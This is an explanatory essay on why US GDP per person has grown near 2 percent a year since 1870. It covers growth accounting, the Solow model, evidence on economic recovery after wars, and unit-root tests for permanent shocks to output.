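# Why long-run economic growth has stayed steady through wars and policy changes, and whether it has slowed

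## The steady growth trend and the terms needed to discuss it

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually track it by GDP per person, the inflation-adjusted value of a country's yearly output divided by its population. In the United States, GDP per person has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, a depression and the arrival of the income tax, mass schooling and a large federal government. In about 2018, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked why. The blog Nintil quotes him as calling US output over the past 150 years or so, drawn on a logarithmic scale, "very weirdly smooth". He wanted to know what determines the slope, and whether to conclude that "almost nothing will affect the economy over the long run". But he noted that growth rates differ a great deal between countries, so something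 must affect them.

Collison asked about total output. Total output grows partly because the population grows, by about 1.5 percent a year according to Nintil, so most of the literature uses GDP per person instead.

### The American series since 1870

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2016), a survey by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, reports that US GDP per person rose nearly 17-fold, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices. Growth averaged 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007, with 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it averaged 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973, 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995 and 2.13 percent from 1995 to 2007. Growth was therefore steady only in a loose sense, since the rate in the fastest of these periods was about 40 percent higher than in the slowest. That range still looks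 narrow compared with earlier changes. In Western Europe and the United States together, growth averaged 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820 and 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900.

The Great Depression was the largest fall below the trend. Jones puts the drop in GDP per person at nearly 20 percent in four years. That looks low, because total output in the official accounts fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 while the population was still growing. By 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak, but income was still well below a 2 percent trend line drawn from 1929, because ten years of growth at that rate would have added 22 percent. Wartime production then raised income above the line.

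The pandemic's effect was very small by comparison. GDP per person fell 2.6 percent in 2020 and rose 5.8 percent in 2021, according to *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2025), a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It grew 1.9, 2.0 and 1.9 percent in the next three years. Growth over the five years averaged about 1.8 percent a year.

The most recent reading is also close to the old rate. As of late October, FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026) put GDP per person in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.8 percent above its level a year earlier. A month later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported a revision of that quarter's growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) traced the revision to consumer spending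 and to business investment, mostly related to AI. The 4.3 percent figure measures growth in total output, not output per person, and it is annualised, meaning that it shows how much output would grow in a year if every quarter matched this one. The revision adds only about a quarter of its 0.9 points to growth over the year, which would lift growth per person from 1.8 to roughly 2.0 percent.

Growth in a single quarter is poor evidence of a trend. Brown puts growth at 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5 percent and revised it to 2.2 percent two months later, according to its *GDP Price Index* (2026).

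### Productivity and growth accounting

GDP per person can rise because people produce more in each hour or because they work more hours. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, measures only the first. The two measures can grow at different rates for decades. Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017) points out that hours worked per person rose in the 1960s and 1970s, as the baby boomers and many more women entered the labour force, which sped up growth in GDP per person. The retirement of the baby boomers now slows it. From 1870 to 1970, when American growth was at its strongest, the typical employee's working week became much shorter, so output per hour rose more than GDP per person did.

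Growth accounting goes a step further and divides labour productivity growth among its sources. Jones uses a version that comes down to one line:

growth of Y/L = [α/(1 − α)] × growth of K/Y + growth of H/L + growth of Z

Here Y is output, L is hours worked and K is the stock of physical capital, such as machines and buildings. H is labour adjusted for skill, so H/L rises when the workforce becomes better educated. α is the weight of capital in production, usually taken to be about a third. Z is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Economists have data on every term except Z, which they calculate by subtraction.

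The capital term is the ratio of capital to output (K/Y). When technology improves, firms earn more and invest more, so some of the growth in capital is itself a result of TFP growth, and using K/Y credits that part to TFP. It also puts Z in labour-augmenting units, which means that a 1 percent rise in Z has the same effect as 1 percent more labour. With α at a third, TFP growth in these units is one and a half times the figure statistical agencies usually publish. TFP figures from different sources often disagree for this reason alone.

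Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Jones attributes 0.1 points of that to the capital-output ratio, 0.3 to the make-up of the workforce and 2.0 to TFP (the parts sum to 2.4 because of rounding). The later paper *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) attributes 1.3 points of the 2 percent annual growth in GDP per person since the 1950s to TFP, 0.5 to human capital (mainly education), 0.2 to a rising share of the population in work and none to the capital-output ratio. TFP is the largest item in both breakdowns, so explaining steady growth depends largely on explaining TFP growth.

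TFP is a residual, so it reflects technology, how well an economy matches workers and capital to their best uses, and any error in the other terms. The common shorthand of treating TFP as technology is therefore only partly right. In 1956, the economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a measure of our ignorance.

The question of why growth is steady applies mainly to frontier economies, whose productivity is near the highest in the world. A poor country can grow at 6 or 8 percent a year for a time by adopting methods already used elsewhere. A frontier economy has little left to copy, so it must grow through new ideas. Jones follows the usual practice of using the United States to represent the frontier over the past century.

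### Level effects and growth effects

Economists say a policy has a level effect if it makes a country permanently richer without making it grow permanently faster. A policy has a growth effect if it changes the long-run growth rate. Suppose income grows at 2 percent a year. A reform that, over ten years, makes income 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and does nothing more, has a level effect. A reform that permanently raises the growth rate to 2.2 percent has a growth effect.

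| | Start | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 100 | 122 | 269 | 724 |
| Level effect of 10 percent | 100 | 134 | 296 | 797 |
| Growth effect of 0.2 points | 100 | 124 | 297 | 881 |

In its first decade, the reform with only a level effect produces growth of almost 3 percent a year, so an observer could easily mistake it for the more powerful reform. The two economies are equally rich after 50 years. The one with the growth effect becomes clearly richer only later, so even 150 years of data give few chances to tell the two kinds of change apart.

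Schooling is the standard example of a level effect. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers researchers whose productivity rises by 5 percent with each year of education. If every researcher always receives 20 years of education, they are all more productive than unschooled workers, but only by a constant amount. In the twentieth century, however, the average schooling of the American labour force rose by just under one year per decade. Since each year raises productivity by roughly 6 percent, Jones estimates that education added about half a percentage point to annual growth. A long series of level effects can therefore look exactly like a steady growth rate, but education's contribution lasts only as long as attainment keeps rising.

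### Why the chart looks so straight

Nearly every account of the 2 percent trend rests on a logarithmic chart. On an ordinary chart equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of money. On a logarithmic chart they stand for equal ratios, so the step from $2,000 to $4,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. If income starts at y₀ and grows at a constant rate g, then after t years it is y₀(1 + g)ᵗ, and taking logarithms gives

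log y = log y₀ + t × log(1 + g)

This is the equation of a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. A logarithmic scale is the right one for comparing distant periods. On an ordinary chart, a modern recession of a few percent can look bigger than the Great Depression because incomes are now so much higher. Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Persistence of Long Run U.S. Growth* (2013) notes that on a logarithmic chart the Depression is clearly larger than the recession of 2008.

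But the same scale makes important differences in growth hard to see. Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent for 100 years and then at 1.5 percent for 50. Over those 50 years income multiplies by 2.11 instead of 2.69, which leaves it about 22 percent lower than it would have been. This loss is permanent and larger than the fall Jones gives for the Depression. Yet on a 150-year chart that just fits the 2 percent line, the slower path ends only about 8 percent of the chart's height below it. A line climbing at 45 degrees would flatten to about 37 degrees, which most people would call a slight bend.

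Nintil tested how irregular growth can be and still look exponential. It added random noise, two S-shaped steps and two bell-shaped bumps to an exponential curve, then raised the curve's growth rate by a tenth from 1950 onwards. A simple exponential still fitted the result. In a second example, population growth fell by half, and the curve still looked almost straight on a logarithmic chart. So Collison was right that the line looks straight, but its straightness is weaker evidence of a constant growth rate than it seems.

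The online note *The 2% per capita growth rule* suggests that the rule comes from hindsight, because people focus on the two ends of the chart, forget how large the deviations in the middle were, and never ask what rule they would have drawn up in 1970 or 1990. Jones's averages allow a rough check. A forecaster in 1929 who extended the growth of the previous 59 years would have put income in 2007 far too low, since actual income was over 40 percent higher than that forecast. One who extended the pace of 1950 to 1973 would have overshot 2007 by about a fifth. The trend therefore fits past data much better than it would have predicted future income. Still, both forecasters would have come much closer than anyone who expected growth to stop or to double, and Conversable Economist reasonably asks people who predict a boom or a collapse to take the 2 percent record seriously.

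### Output before 1929

The official American accounts begin in 1929, and figures for earlier years are reconstructions. Long charts splice the two together, which means the compiler rescales the older series to match the official one in the year they join, keeping the older series' growth rates. Jones took his early figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison in 2016 and from Robert Barro and José Ursúa in 2023, and the 2 percent line fits both versions.

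The reconstructions go back largely to estimates that Simon Kuznets made from the 1930s onwards. John Kendrick and Robert Gallman later revised them. Kuznets had reasonable records of commodity output, the goods that farms, mines and factories produced, but very little data on trade and services. He estimated the output of those sectors by assuming a ratio between it and the output of goods.

That method can make the early economy look more volatile than it was. Goods production swings more over the business cycle than services do, so a series that infers services from goods will exaggerate booms and slumps. *The Prewar Business Cycle Reconsidered* (Romer, 1989) argues this about gross national product (GNP), which is similar to GDP but counts the output of a country's residents. The traditional estimates assume that GNP moves about one for one with commodity output. Romer instead estimated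 the relationship from 1909–28 and 1947–85, when data on both were available, and applied it to 1869–1908. In the new estimates, the early business cycles are milder, and much of the apparent fall in volatility after the Second World War disappears.

Balke and Gordon (1989), in *The Estimation of Prewar Gross National Product*, responded with new data. They added direct measures of output in transport, communications and construction, along with better evidence on consumer prices. Their series is as volatile on average as the traditional one, though some cycles are smaller and others larger. Balke and Gordon have the advantage of measuring sectors that Romer had to infer, but they still had to estimate trade and most services. The data for the calibration period are also disputed. Romer (1987), in *Existing Estimates, New Estimates, and New Interpretations of World War I*, judged the official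 figures for 1909 to 1928 far inferior to Kendrick's.

Interpolation can also err in the other direction. If a compiler has solid figures only for census years and draws a smooth path between them, any slump and recovery in between disappears. Both kinds of error distort the yearly movements, which affects statistical tests of whether the economy returns to its trend. They affect the trend itself much less, because average growth between two fixed points is the same however bumpy the path.

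The fixed points could be wrong. Balke and Gordon assume, without testing it, that the trend of the older estimates is accurate, and they report that economists generally accept it. If the level for 1870 were off by 10 percent, average growth would change by about 0.16 percentage points from 1870 to 1929, and by about 0.07 from 1870 to 2007. An error of that size could account for a third of the difference between growth before and after 1929, but it could not change a growth rate of 2 percent to 1 or 3 percent.

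Nintil defends GDP figures against the broader suspicion that they are too poor to show anything, arguing that several organisations calculate them separately and broadly agree. This agreement is reassuring for recent decades, but less so for the nineteenth century, because the standard American series for that period are revisions of the same work by Kuznets.

Collison's question therefore has three parts. Is the steady growth real, after allowing for the chart's design, the choice of dates and the reconstructed data for the early years? If so, what has kept growth near 2 percent while schooling, taxes, technology and the size of government changed so much? And has the steady growth ended, given that productivity growth slowed after 1973 and stayed weak for decades, apart from a revival around the turn of the century?

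## 1938 to the 1960s: war destruction, recovery and the first theory of steady growth

At the end of the 1930s, American income was still well below its old trend line, and some economists doubted that it would return to it. The best known was Alvin Hansen of Harvard. In his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), he warned of secular (long-lasting) stagnation, with "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and depressions that feed on themselves.

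Hansen reasoned that because households save part of what they earn, total spending falls short of what a fully employed economy can produce unless firms invest enough to fill the gap. In the nineteenth century, firms invested on a huge scale because the population was growing, settlers were opening new territory, and inventors kept creating new industries. American output had grown by nearly 4 percent a year up to the First World War, more than half of which came from growth in the labour force, and the capital stock had grown about as fast as output. From this Hansen estimated that population growth accounted for about 60 percent of American capital formation in the second half of the century. By 1938 there was no new territory left to settle. The population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing by only half that in the 1930s, and forecasters expected a third of the 1920s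 increase in the 1940s. Technology was the only remaining reason to invest heavily, and Hansen saw no new industry on the scale of the railway or the car.

Hansen feared mass unemployment unless the government spent heavily, not an end to growth in income per person. He thought a country with a stationary population could keep raising income per person at the old pace with half the usual investment. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, also describes the dispute as more about jobs and the size of government than about GDP. So the failure of the forecast is weaker evidence about the growth trend than it first appears.

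The forecast failed, even though the end of the war severely tested the economy. Henderson (2010) recounts in *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* that the federal government cut its purchases from 44 percent of GNP in 1944 to 8.9 percent in 1948. Between 1945 and 1947, the armed forces shrank by 10.5 million people and industry shed another 10.2 million military jobs. In 1943 the economist Paul Samuelson had warned that a sudden demobilisation would bring the worst unemployment any economy had ever faced, but unemployment peaked at 3.9 percent in 1946. According to Fogel, the recession of 1945 lasted eight months and was followed by a 37-month expansion.

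Part of the explanation is that the United States added about 19 million people in the 1940s, not the 5 million or so that Hansen expected. Henderson credits the end of price controls and rationing, and the release of workers and materials to private firms. Another common explanation, compatible with Henderson's, is that households spent the savings they had built up during the war, when they could not buy cars or refrigerators. In Hansen's defense, the government never shrank back to its size in the 1920s, and unemployment fell below 3 percent only in 1953, after three years of war in Korea. This defense is fair for 1953 but weaker for 1948, when the economy was booming after a 75 percent cut in federal purchases.

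### Kaldor's constant growth rates

After the depression and the war, economists began to ask why growth was so regular. In his 1961 paper *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed "stylised facts", broad tendencies that a theory of growth should reproduce. In his account, output per worker grows steadily over long periods, with no tendency to slow down. Capital per worker also keeps rising, while the ratio of capital to output and the rate of profit have no trend. Growth rates differ between countries.

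In 1938, Hansen concluded from estimates by the economist Paul Douglas that capital had grown roughly in line with output for 50 years or more. Because the capital-output ratio is so stable, it contributes little to growth in Jones's growth accounting.

Kaldor offered his list as a starting point for theory and did not test it statistically. Robert Solow, whose model became the standard explanation for the items on it, later joked that Kaldor's facts were certainly stylised, but that one could question whether they were facts. The American record partly supports both men, because growth there has been steady enough to need explaining but not constant. Western growth was close to zero before 1820, so the claim of steady growth can hold only for economies that have already industrialised.

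### The Solow model

Solow, who taught at MIT, had published his model in 1956, before Kaldor's list appeared. Trevor Swan published a very similar one in Australia the same year. It starts with a production function, a formula that links output to the inputs that produce it:

Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. In this version, better technology works like extra workers, as Z did in the growth accounting above. α is again the weight of capital, about a third.

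If capital and labour both double, output doubles. But if capital grows by 10 percent and labour stays the same, output grows by only about 3.2 percent, because the same workers have to run more machines. Each further addition of capital raises output by less. Economists call this diminishing returns, and the rest of the model depends on it.

Households save a fixed share of output, s, and all of it becomes investment. A fixed share of the capital stock, δ, wears out each year. The capital stock therefore grows at the rate

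growth of K = s × (Y/K) − δ

When the ratio of output to capital (Y/K) is high, the capital stock grows fast. As capital accumulates, diminishing returns lower Y/K and the capital stock grows more slowly.

The number of workers grows at a rate n and technology grows at a rate g. The model explains neither. Together they make the "effective" workforce AL grow at n + g. If capital is growing faster than that, the capital-output ratio rises and the growth of capital slows. If capital is growing more slowly, the ratio falls and growth speeds up. Either way the economy moves towards a steady state, in which capital, effective labour and output all grow at n + g and the capital-output ratio no longer changes:

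K/Y = s/(n + g + δ)

Suppose households save 24 percent of output, the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology by 2 percent, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The capital stock settles at three times yearly output. Total output then grows at 3 percent a year and output per worker at 2 percent, the same rate as technology.

The saving rate affects the level of output per worker but not that long-run growth rate. If households began to save 30 percent of output, the capital-output ratio would rise from 3 to 3.75, and output per worker would end up about 12 percent higher than otherwise. Growth would exceed 2 percent during the transition and then return to 2 percent.

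### What the model predicts after a war

A war that destroys capital sets off the same process. If bombing destroys 30 percent of the capital in the economy above but leaves its workers and technology intact, capital falls to 0.7 times its previous level. Since 0.7 to the power of one third is 0.888, output falls by about 11 percent. Output falls much less than capital because more workers share each surviving machine and building, so each one adds more to production.

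Investment then outruns wear and tear by more than usual. The capital-output ratio closes its gap at a yearly rate of

(1 − α) × (n + g + δ) = ⅔ × 8 percent = 5.3 percent

At that rate, half the gap closes in about 13 years (0.693 divided by 0.053). Output takes almost as long to recover half its shortfall.

| Years after the loss | Output per worker, with no war = 100 | Yearly growth since the row above |
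|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | |
| 5 | 91.5 | 2.6 percent |
| 10 | 93.6 | 2.4 percent |
| 20 | 96.3 | 2.3 percent |
| 30 | 97.8 | 2.2 percent |

Rebuilding therefore adds about 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth in the first five years, and less after that. An economy that lost half its capital would gain about 1.3 points. A long logarithmic chart would show a drop and then a slow return to the old line, which is roughly the pattern the 2 percent trend seems to show after every shock.

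### Why Germany and Japan grew so fast

The postwar booms were far larger than rebuilding alone can explain. Fogel reports that income per person in Western Europe grew by about 3.8 percent a year during the Golden Age, the boom usually dated from 1950 to 1973, compared with a long-term average of 1.9 percent. Over those 23 years, the difference would leave income about 53 percent above the path it would have followed at the old rate. Replacing 30 percent of the capital stock raises output by only 13 percent in total, and replacing half of it raises output by 26 percent. The gap is even larger in Japan, where income per person rose tenfold in four decades, or about 5.9 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, it would have little more than doubled.

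Most of the rest was probably catch-up. European and Japanese firms in 1950 used much less advanced methods than American firms and could copy the American ones. In the model, their A could grow much faster than the frontier's until the gap narrowed. Institutional change may have helped them copy faster. Fogel's list of proposed causes includes lower trade barriers, successful macroeconomic policy, an educated workforce, labour that could move into industry, and reconstruction aid that rebuilt factories with newer technology. It also includes the weakness of vested interests, an idea the economist Mancur Olson developed in 1982. He argued that cartels, unions and lobbies build up during long periods of stability and block new methods, and that defeat and occupation swept many of them away.

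Fogel does not estimate how much each of these causes contributed, but his figures for 1950 to 1999 allow a rough comparison. Total output rose 8.4-fold in Spain, 5.5-fold in Germany, 5.2-fold in France and 3.2-fold in Britain. Spain's growth fits catch-up well, because the country was poor and had a great deal to copy. It is harder to explain by wartime defeat or postwar reconstruction, because Spain stayed out of the Second World War, though it had fought a civil war in the 1930s, and Franco's regime lasted until 1975. Britain's slow growth fits both the catch-up and wartime defeat explanations, since Britain was richer than the others in 1950 and its institutions had survived the war intact.

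### Evidence from countries, cities and districts

In an early attempt to measure recovery across countries, published in 1977 and 1980, the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared output after the two world wars with the output expected from each country's prewar growth. According to the summary in Miguel and Roland (2011), *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, the wars' economic effects mostly faded within 15 to 20 years in both capitalist and socialist economies, and growth returned to its prewar trend. The losers took longest to recover but then grew fast enough to catch up, a pattern Organski and Kugler named the phoenix factor.

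This pace is faster than in the worked case, where output recovers only about two-thirds of its shortfall in 20 years. But the comparison probably overstates how quickly economies recover from war. The countries defeated in 1945 were also catching up with American technology, which would have returned them to their prewar trend lines sooner than rebuilding alone. The method also assumes that output would have followed the prewar trend line without the war, although growth rates in several countries changed around the wars.

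Evidence from within one country avoids some of this, because all the places in it share the same national boom. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), studied whether the Japanese cities that lost the most people between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest between 1947 and 1960. Their sample covered 303 cities. To separate war damage from other causes of population change, they used only the part of the wartime change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head. They estimated a coefficient of −1.05, where 0 would mean that cities regained none of what they had lost and −1 that they regained all of it. After allowing for each city's growth before the war, they found that cities had recovered about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Rebuilding subsidies made little difference, partly because the sums were small and policy favoured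 rural areas. The four cities that received the most per head were small northern cities that American bombers had never attacked.

In most cities this happened largely because refugees went home. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1 percent of the population. Hiroshima is a harder test because the atomic bomb immediately killed 20.8 percent of its people, by Davis and Weinstein's figures, which they consider too low, and many Japanese were afraid of radiation. Hiroshima and Nagasaki both still returned to their prewar growth paths, Hiroshima somewhat later than other cities.

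Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery mainly to geography, since bombs do not remove a harbour or a plain. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data on individual city blocks in Hiroshima, supports a different explanation, that people and shops may have returned to the centre because they expected others to do the same. The destroyed centre was again the city's main economic hub within five years, and the observed features of the location do not account for this. Davis and Weinstein (2004) followed up with *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, which covers 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, and found that cities typically also regained their share of national manufacturing.

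Both of Davis and Weinstein's studies of Japan compare cities with one another, so if the war had left every Japanese city permanently 20 percent poorer, neither study would have detected it.

Vietnam is a better place to look for permanent damage, because it was poor. Some economists argue that poor regions can fall into a poverty trap, where people who have lost their capital earn too little to save and rebuild. The Solow model has no poverty trap, since it assumes that people always save the same share of their income. Miguel and Roland tested the two predictions using American military records of the bombs, missiles and rockets that fell on 584 Vietnamese districts. The bombs dropped on Indochina weighed at least three times as much as those dropped in the whole Second World War. About 70 percent of the ordnance landed in a tenth of the districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500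 villages escaped bombing.

Generals do not choose targets at random. If they bombed districts with poor prospects, the bombing would look more harmful than it was. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Diplomats had fixed that line in Geneva in 1954, and the heaviest bombing took place near it, so a district's distance from it affected how heavily it was bombed but had little to do with its economic prospects. They found no robust adverse effect on poverty rates, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density by 2002. Consumption in heavily bombed districts was somewhat lower in the early 1990s but then grew faster.

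The state invested more in heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s, so their recovery was not due to market forces alone. The replication files, *The long-run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (rlmic), include a later correction to the locations of districts and provinces and to the marker for former South Vietnam. Because the method depends on distance from the border, the 2011 estimates are unreliable as precise magnitudes. Comparisons between districts also cannot show how much the war harmed Vietnam as a whole. Income per person in 2005 was about $3,300 in Vietnam and $8,700 in Thailand. Miguel and Roland suggest that Vietnam might be much richer without the war, but they call this speculative because the two countries differ in so many other ways. In an earlier version, *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2006) also cautioned that further work was needed to know whether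 the finding holds elsewhere.

### The price of war for whole economies

The broadest evidence on national losses comes from *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 694 cases since 1870 in which a war began on a country's own territory, with economic data for about 220 of them. It measures how far output moved from the country's earlier trend after the fighting began. In a war of average intensity, with casualties (including the wounded and prisoners) equal to 2 percent of the population, output was almost 10 percent below trend after four years and about 5 percent below after eight. Full recovery took about 12 years. Countries that lost a war between states did worse than those that won.

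Wars might follow economic trouble as well as cause it. Federle and colleagues found that weak growth helps to predict civil and colonial wars, but found no such pattern for wars between states. When they kept only wars between states and dropped six with short-term economic motives, their estimates of the loss hardly changed. The estimates depend much more on which wars are counted. Federle and colleagues (2024) put the average fall at 20 percent in a draft limited to wars between states, and at 30 percent in an early working paper on large wars between states.

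The capital stock at the war site fell by a little over 4 percent, which would lower output by only about 1.4 percent in the Solow model with a capital share of a third. Total factor productivity fell immediately and sharply, so most of the initial damage came from disruption, such as lost workers, broken supply lines and closed markets, and much less from destroyed buildings. Disruption can end faster than firms can rebuild. The average economy closed half of its output gap between the fourth and eighth years, while closing half the gap would take about 12 years in the worked case. The worked case therefore describes recovery from a loss of capital well, but it is a poor account of the typical war.

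The United States was never a war site in this dataset, because Federle and colleagues leave out Pearl Harbor and the fighting on remote islands. Output did not fall on average in countries that fought only on foreign territory, probably because military spending offset the lost trade. American income's steady path through two world wars is therefore weak evidence of how well an economy withstands destruction, and the European and Japanese records are more informative.

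### Where the evidence conflicts

The studies of Japan and Vietnam find no lasting local damage, but not every bombed place recovered. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the American bombing of Laos to slower growth and a slower shift out of farming in a country that remains among the world's poorest. Unexploded bombs, which keep farmland out of use and cost a great deal to remove, are one likely reason Laos fared worse than Japan. That explanation is incomplete, since Vietnam has unexploded bombs too. The evidence from Germany is mixed. According to Miguel and Roland, one study found that German cities returned to their old paths after the Second World War, as Japanese cities did, while a later one found some evidence that heavy bombing could move a city onto a new path.

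Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. A city can regain its rank within a country that is still poorer than it would have been without the war, and a country can return to its old growth rate without returning to its old trend line. The results for Japanese cities and Vietnamese districts show that local damage need not last, which is consistent with Federle and colleagues' finding that national losses are large for a decade. Laos is an exception to rapid recovery, and it suggests that the outcome depends on whether people can safely use the land again and whether anyone pays to rebuild.

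### What survived the bombing, and what the model leaves out

Suppose a war wiped out 30 percent of a country's technology but left its capital intact. In the Solow model, output would fall by 21 percent at once. It would then keep falling, because the poorer economy would invest too little to maintain its old capital stock, and it would end up permanently 30 percent below its former path. Most of the bombed countries did recover, so they cannot have permanently lost much of their ability to produce. Engineers still knew how to run a steel mill after it had burned down, and the drop in measured productivity that Federle and colleagues found was mostly temporary. Knowledge and skills seem to survive bombing much better than buildings do, though a country can still lose them when war kills people, drives them abroad and closes schools.

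This explains why the loss of capital does not change the long-run trend, but it does not explain the trend itself. In the worked case, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year because technology is assumed to grow at that rate. If the assumed rate were 1 or 4 percent, output per worker would grow steadily at that rate instead, and the economy would return to that path after a war just as reliably. Solow was open about how much this left out. In 1957 he estimated that technical change, which his model takes as given, accounted for seven-eighths of the rise in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949, and capital for the rest.

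The return to the old line depends on the same assumption. If a war or a depression delayed invention by five years and nobody made up the lost time, income would settle about 9 percent below the old line and then grow at 2 percent a year as before.

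## Since 1982: tests of whether shocks leave permanent marks on output

Since 1982, economists have used long GDP series to test whether depressions and wars cause permanent losses of this kind or whether output always returns to its earlier trend line. Some have also tested whether the growth rate itself has changed, which bears more directly on the 2 percent trend.

### Two equations for a growing economy

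Let y be GDP per person, g its trend growth rate and e the shock that hits the economy in a given year. In the first description, output stays near a fixed line:

log yₜ = a + g × t + uₜ, where uₜ = ρ × uₜ₋₁ + eₜ and ρ is less than 1

Here u is the gap between output and the line. A fraction ρ of last year's gap survives into this year and the rest disappears. Economists call such a series trend-stationary. In the second description there is no fixed line:

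log yₜ = log yₜ₋₁ + g + eₜ

When ρ equals 1 in the first description, output grows by g from last year's level, and the effects of shocks are permanent. This property is called a unit root, where "unit" refers to the value 1.

Suppose output suddenly falls by 20 percent in an economy whose trend growth is 2 percent a year, and no further shocks follow.

| Years after the fall | No fall | Fast return (ρ = 0.8) | Slow return (ρ = 0.95) | Unit root (ρ = 1) |
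|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 110 | 103 | 93 | 88 |
| 10 | 122 | 119 | 107 | 98 |
| 20 | 149 | 148 | 137 | 119 |
| 30 | 181 | 181 | 173 | 145 |

The slow return is close to the pace at which lost capital is rebuilt in the Solow model. In the unit-root economy, the loss is still 20 percent after 30 years and will be the same after 300. That economy also grows at 2 percent a year, so a unit root is compatible with a steady growth rate. It means only that shocks permanently change the level of output. Real economies can also recover just part of a loss, and these have a unit root too.

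The two descriptions differ more when shocks keep coming. If a typical yearly shock is 5 percent, output in the fast-return economy will usually be within about 8 percent of its trend line, no matter how many years pass. In the unit-root economy the shocks add up, so a typical forecast will be off by about 35 percent after 50 years.

### Nelson and Plosser's finding and Perron's reply

Output that returns to a line must grow faster than usual after a year in which it was below that line. The standard test, which the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed in the 1970s, looks for this pattern by estimating

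growthₜ = μ + β × t + α × log yₜ₋₁ + terms for growth in recent years + eₜ

where α is ρ − 1. With a unit root α is zero, and with a return to trend it is negative. The researcher calculates how many standard errors the estimate lies below zero. The usual threshold of about 2 does not apply, because a series with a unit root often appears to return to a line by chance. The threshold is about 3.4 instead. The test also treats the unit root as the default, so failing to reject it does not prove that it exists.

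In *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, Nelson and Plosser (1982) applied the test to 14 annual American series, by Campbell and Perron's (1991) count, and could reject a unit root only in the unemployment rate. Many economists had treated recessions as temporary dips below a smooth trend, but if output had a unit root, each recession would probably move the trend itself.

Perron (1989) replied in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that the test goes wrong when the trend line itself has moved. Suppose output follows a straight line until 1929, drops to a parallel line 15 percent lower and stays close to it afterward. A researcher who fits a single line to the whole period will find output above it for decades and then below it for decades, and gaps that long look permanent. Economists call a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend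 a structural break.

Perron therefore allowed the long annual series to drop after the crash of 1929, and the postwar quarterly GNP series to change slope after the oil shock of 1973. With those breaks, he could reject the unit root for most of the series. In Perron's account, only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

This reply makes a large concession, because it still treats the largest shock in the series as permanent. Perron also took the break dates as given, although he knew about the Depression before he ran the test. Anyone who searches a series for the most convenient break date will find one that makes the unit root look unlikely. Lawrence Christiano pressed this objection in 1992. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews responded the same year with a test that tries every possible year and raises the threshold for rejection to allow for the search. On Nelson and Plosser's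 data, they rejected the unit root for fewer series than Perron had, but still rejected it for total GNP and GNP per person. Christiano found little evidence that GNP returned to a broken trend when he used postwar data alone.

### Sixteen countries and their breaks

Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, extended the argument from one country to 16 rich ones, using Maddison's GDP series, which mostly run from 1860 or 1870 to 1989. They could reject the unit root only for the United States when they allowed no breaks, but allowing one break, at whatever date fitted best, let them reject it for GDP per person in 11 of the 16 countries, by a lenient 10 percent standard.

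The Second World War accounts for the break found in Japan, Norway and most of continental Europe, and the First World War for the break in Finland, Sweden and Britain. The breaks in Australia, Canada and the United States came between 1925 and 1929. Nearly all the breaks coincide with a steep fall in output.

Because they had rejected the unit root, Ben-David and Papell could calculate the growth rate each economy was heading towards, which is −β/α in the equation above. For the United States before 1929, β is 0.0090 and α is −0.54, which gives 1.67 percent a year. After 1929 β rises to 0.0113, which gives 2.09 percent. The average for all 16 countries rose much more, from 1.4 percent before the break to 3.1 percent after it.

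Some of that rise was the temporary recovery that the Solow model predicts. Ben-David and Papell therefore excluded the years each country took to return to its old trend line, but growth in the remaining years was still about double its rate before the break. Only the United States and Canada fit the model, returning to roughly their old trend lines and growth rates.

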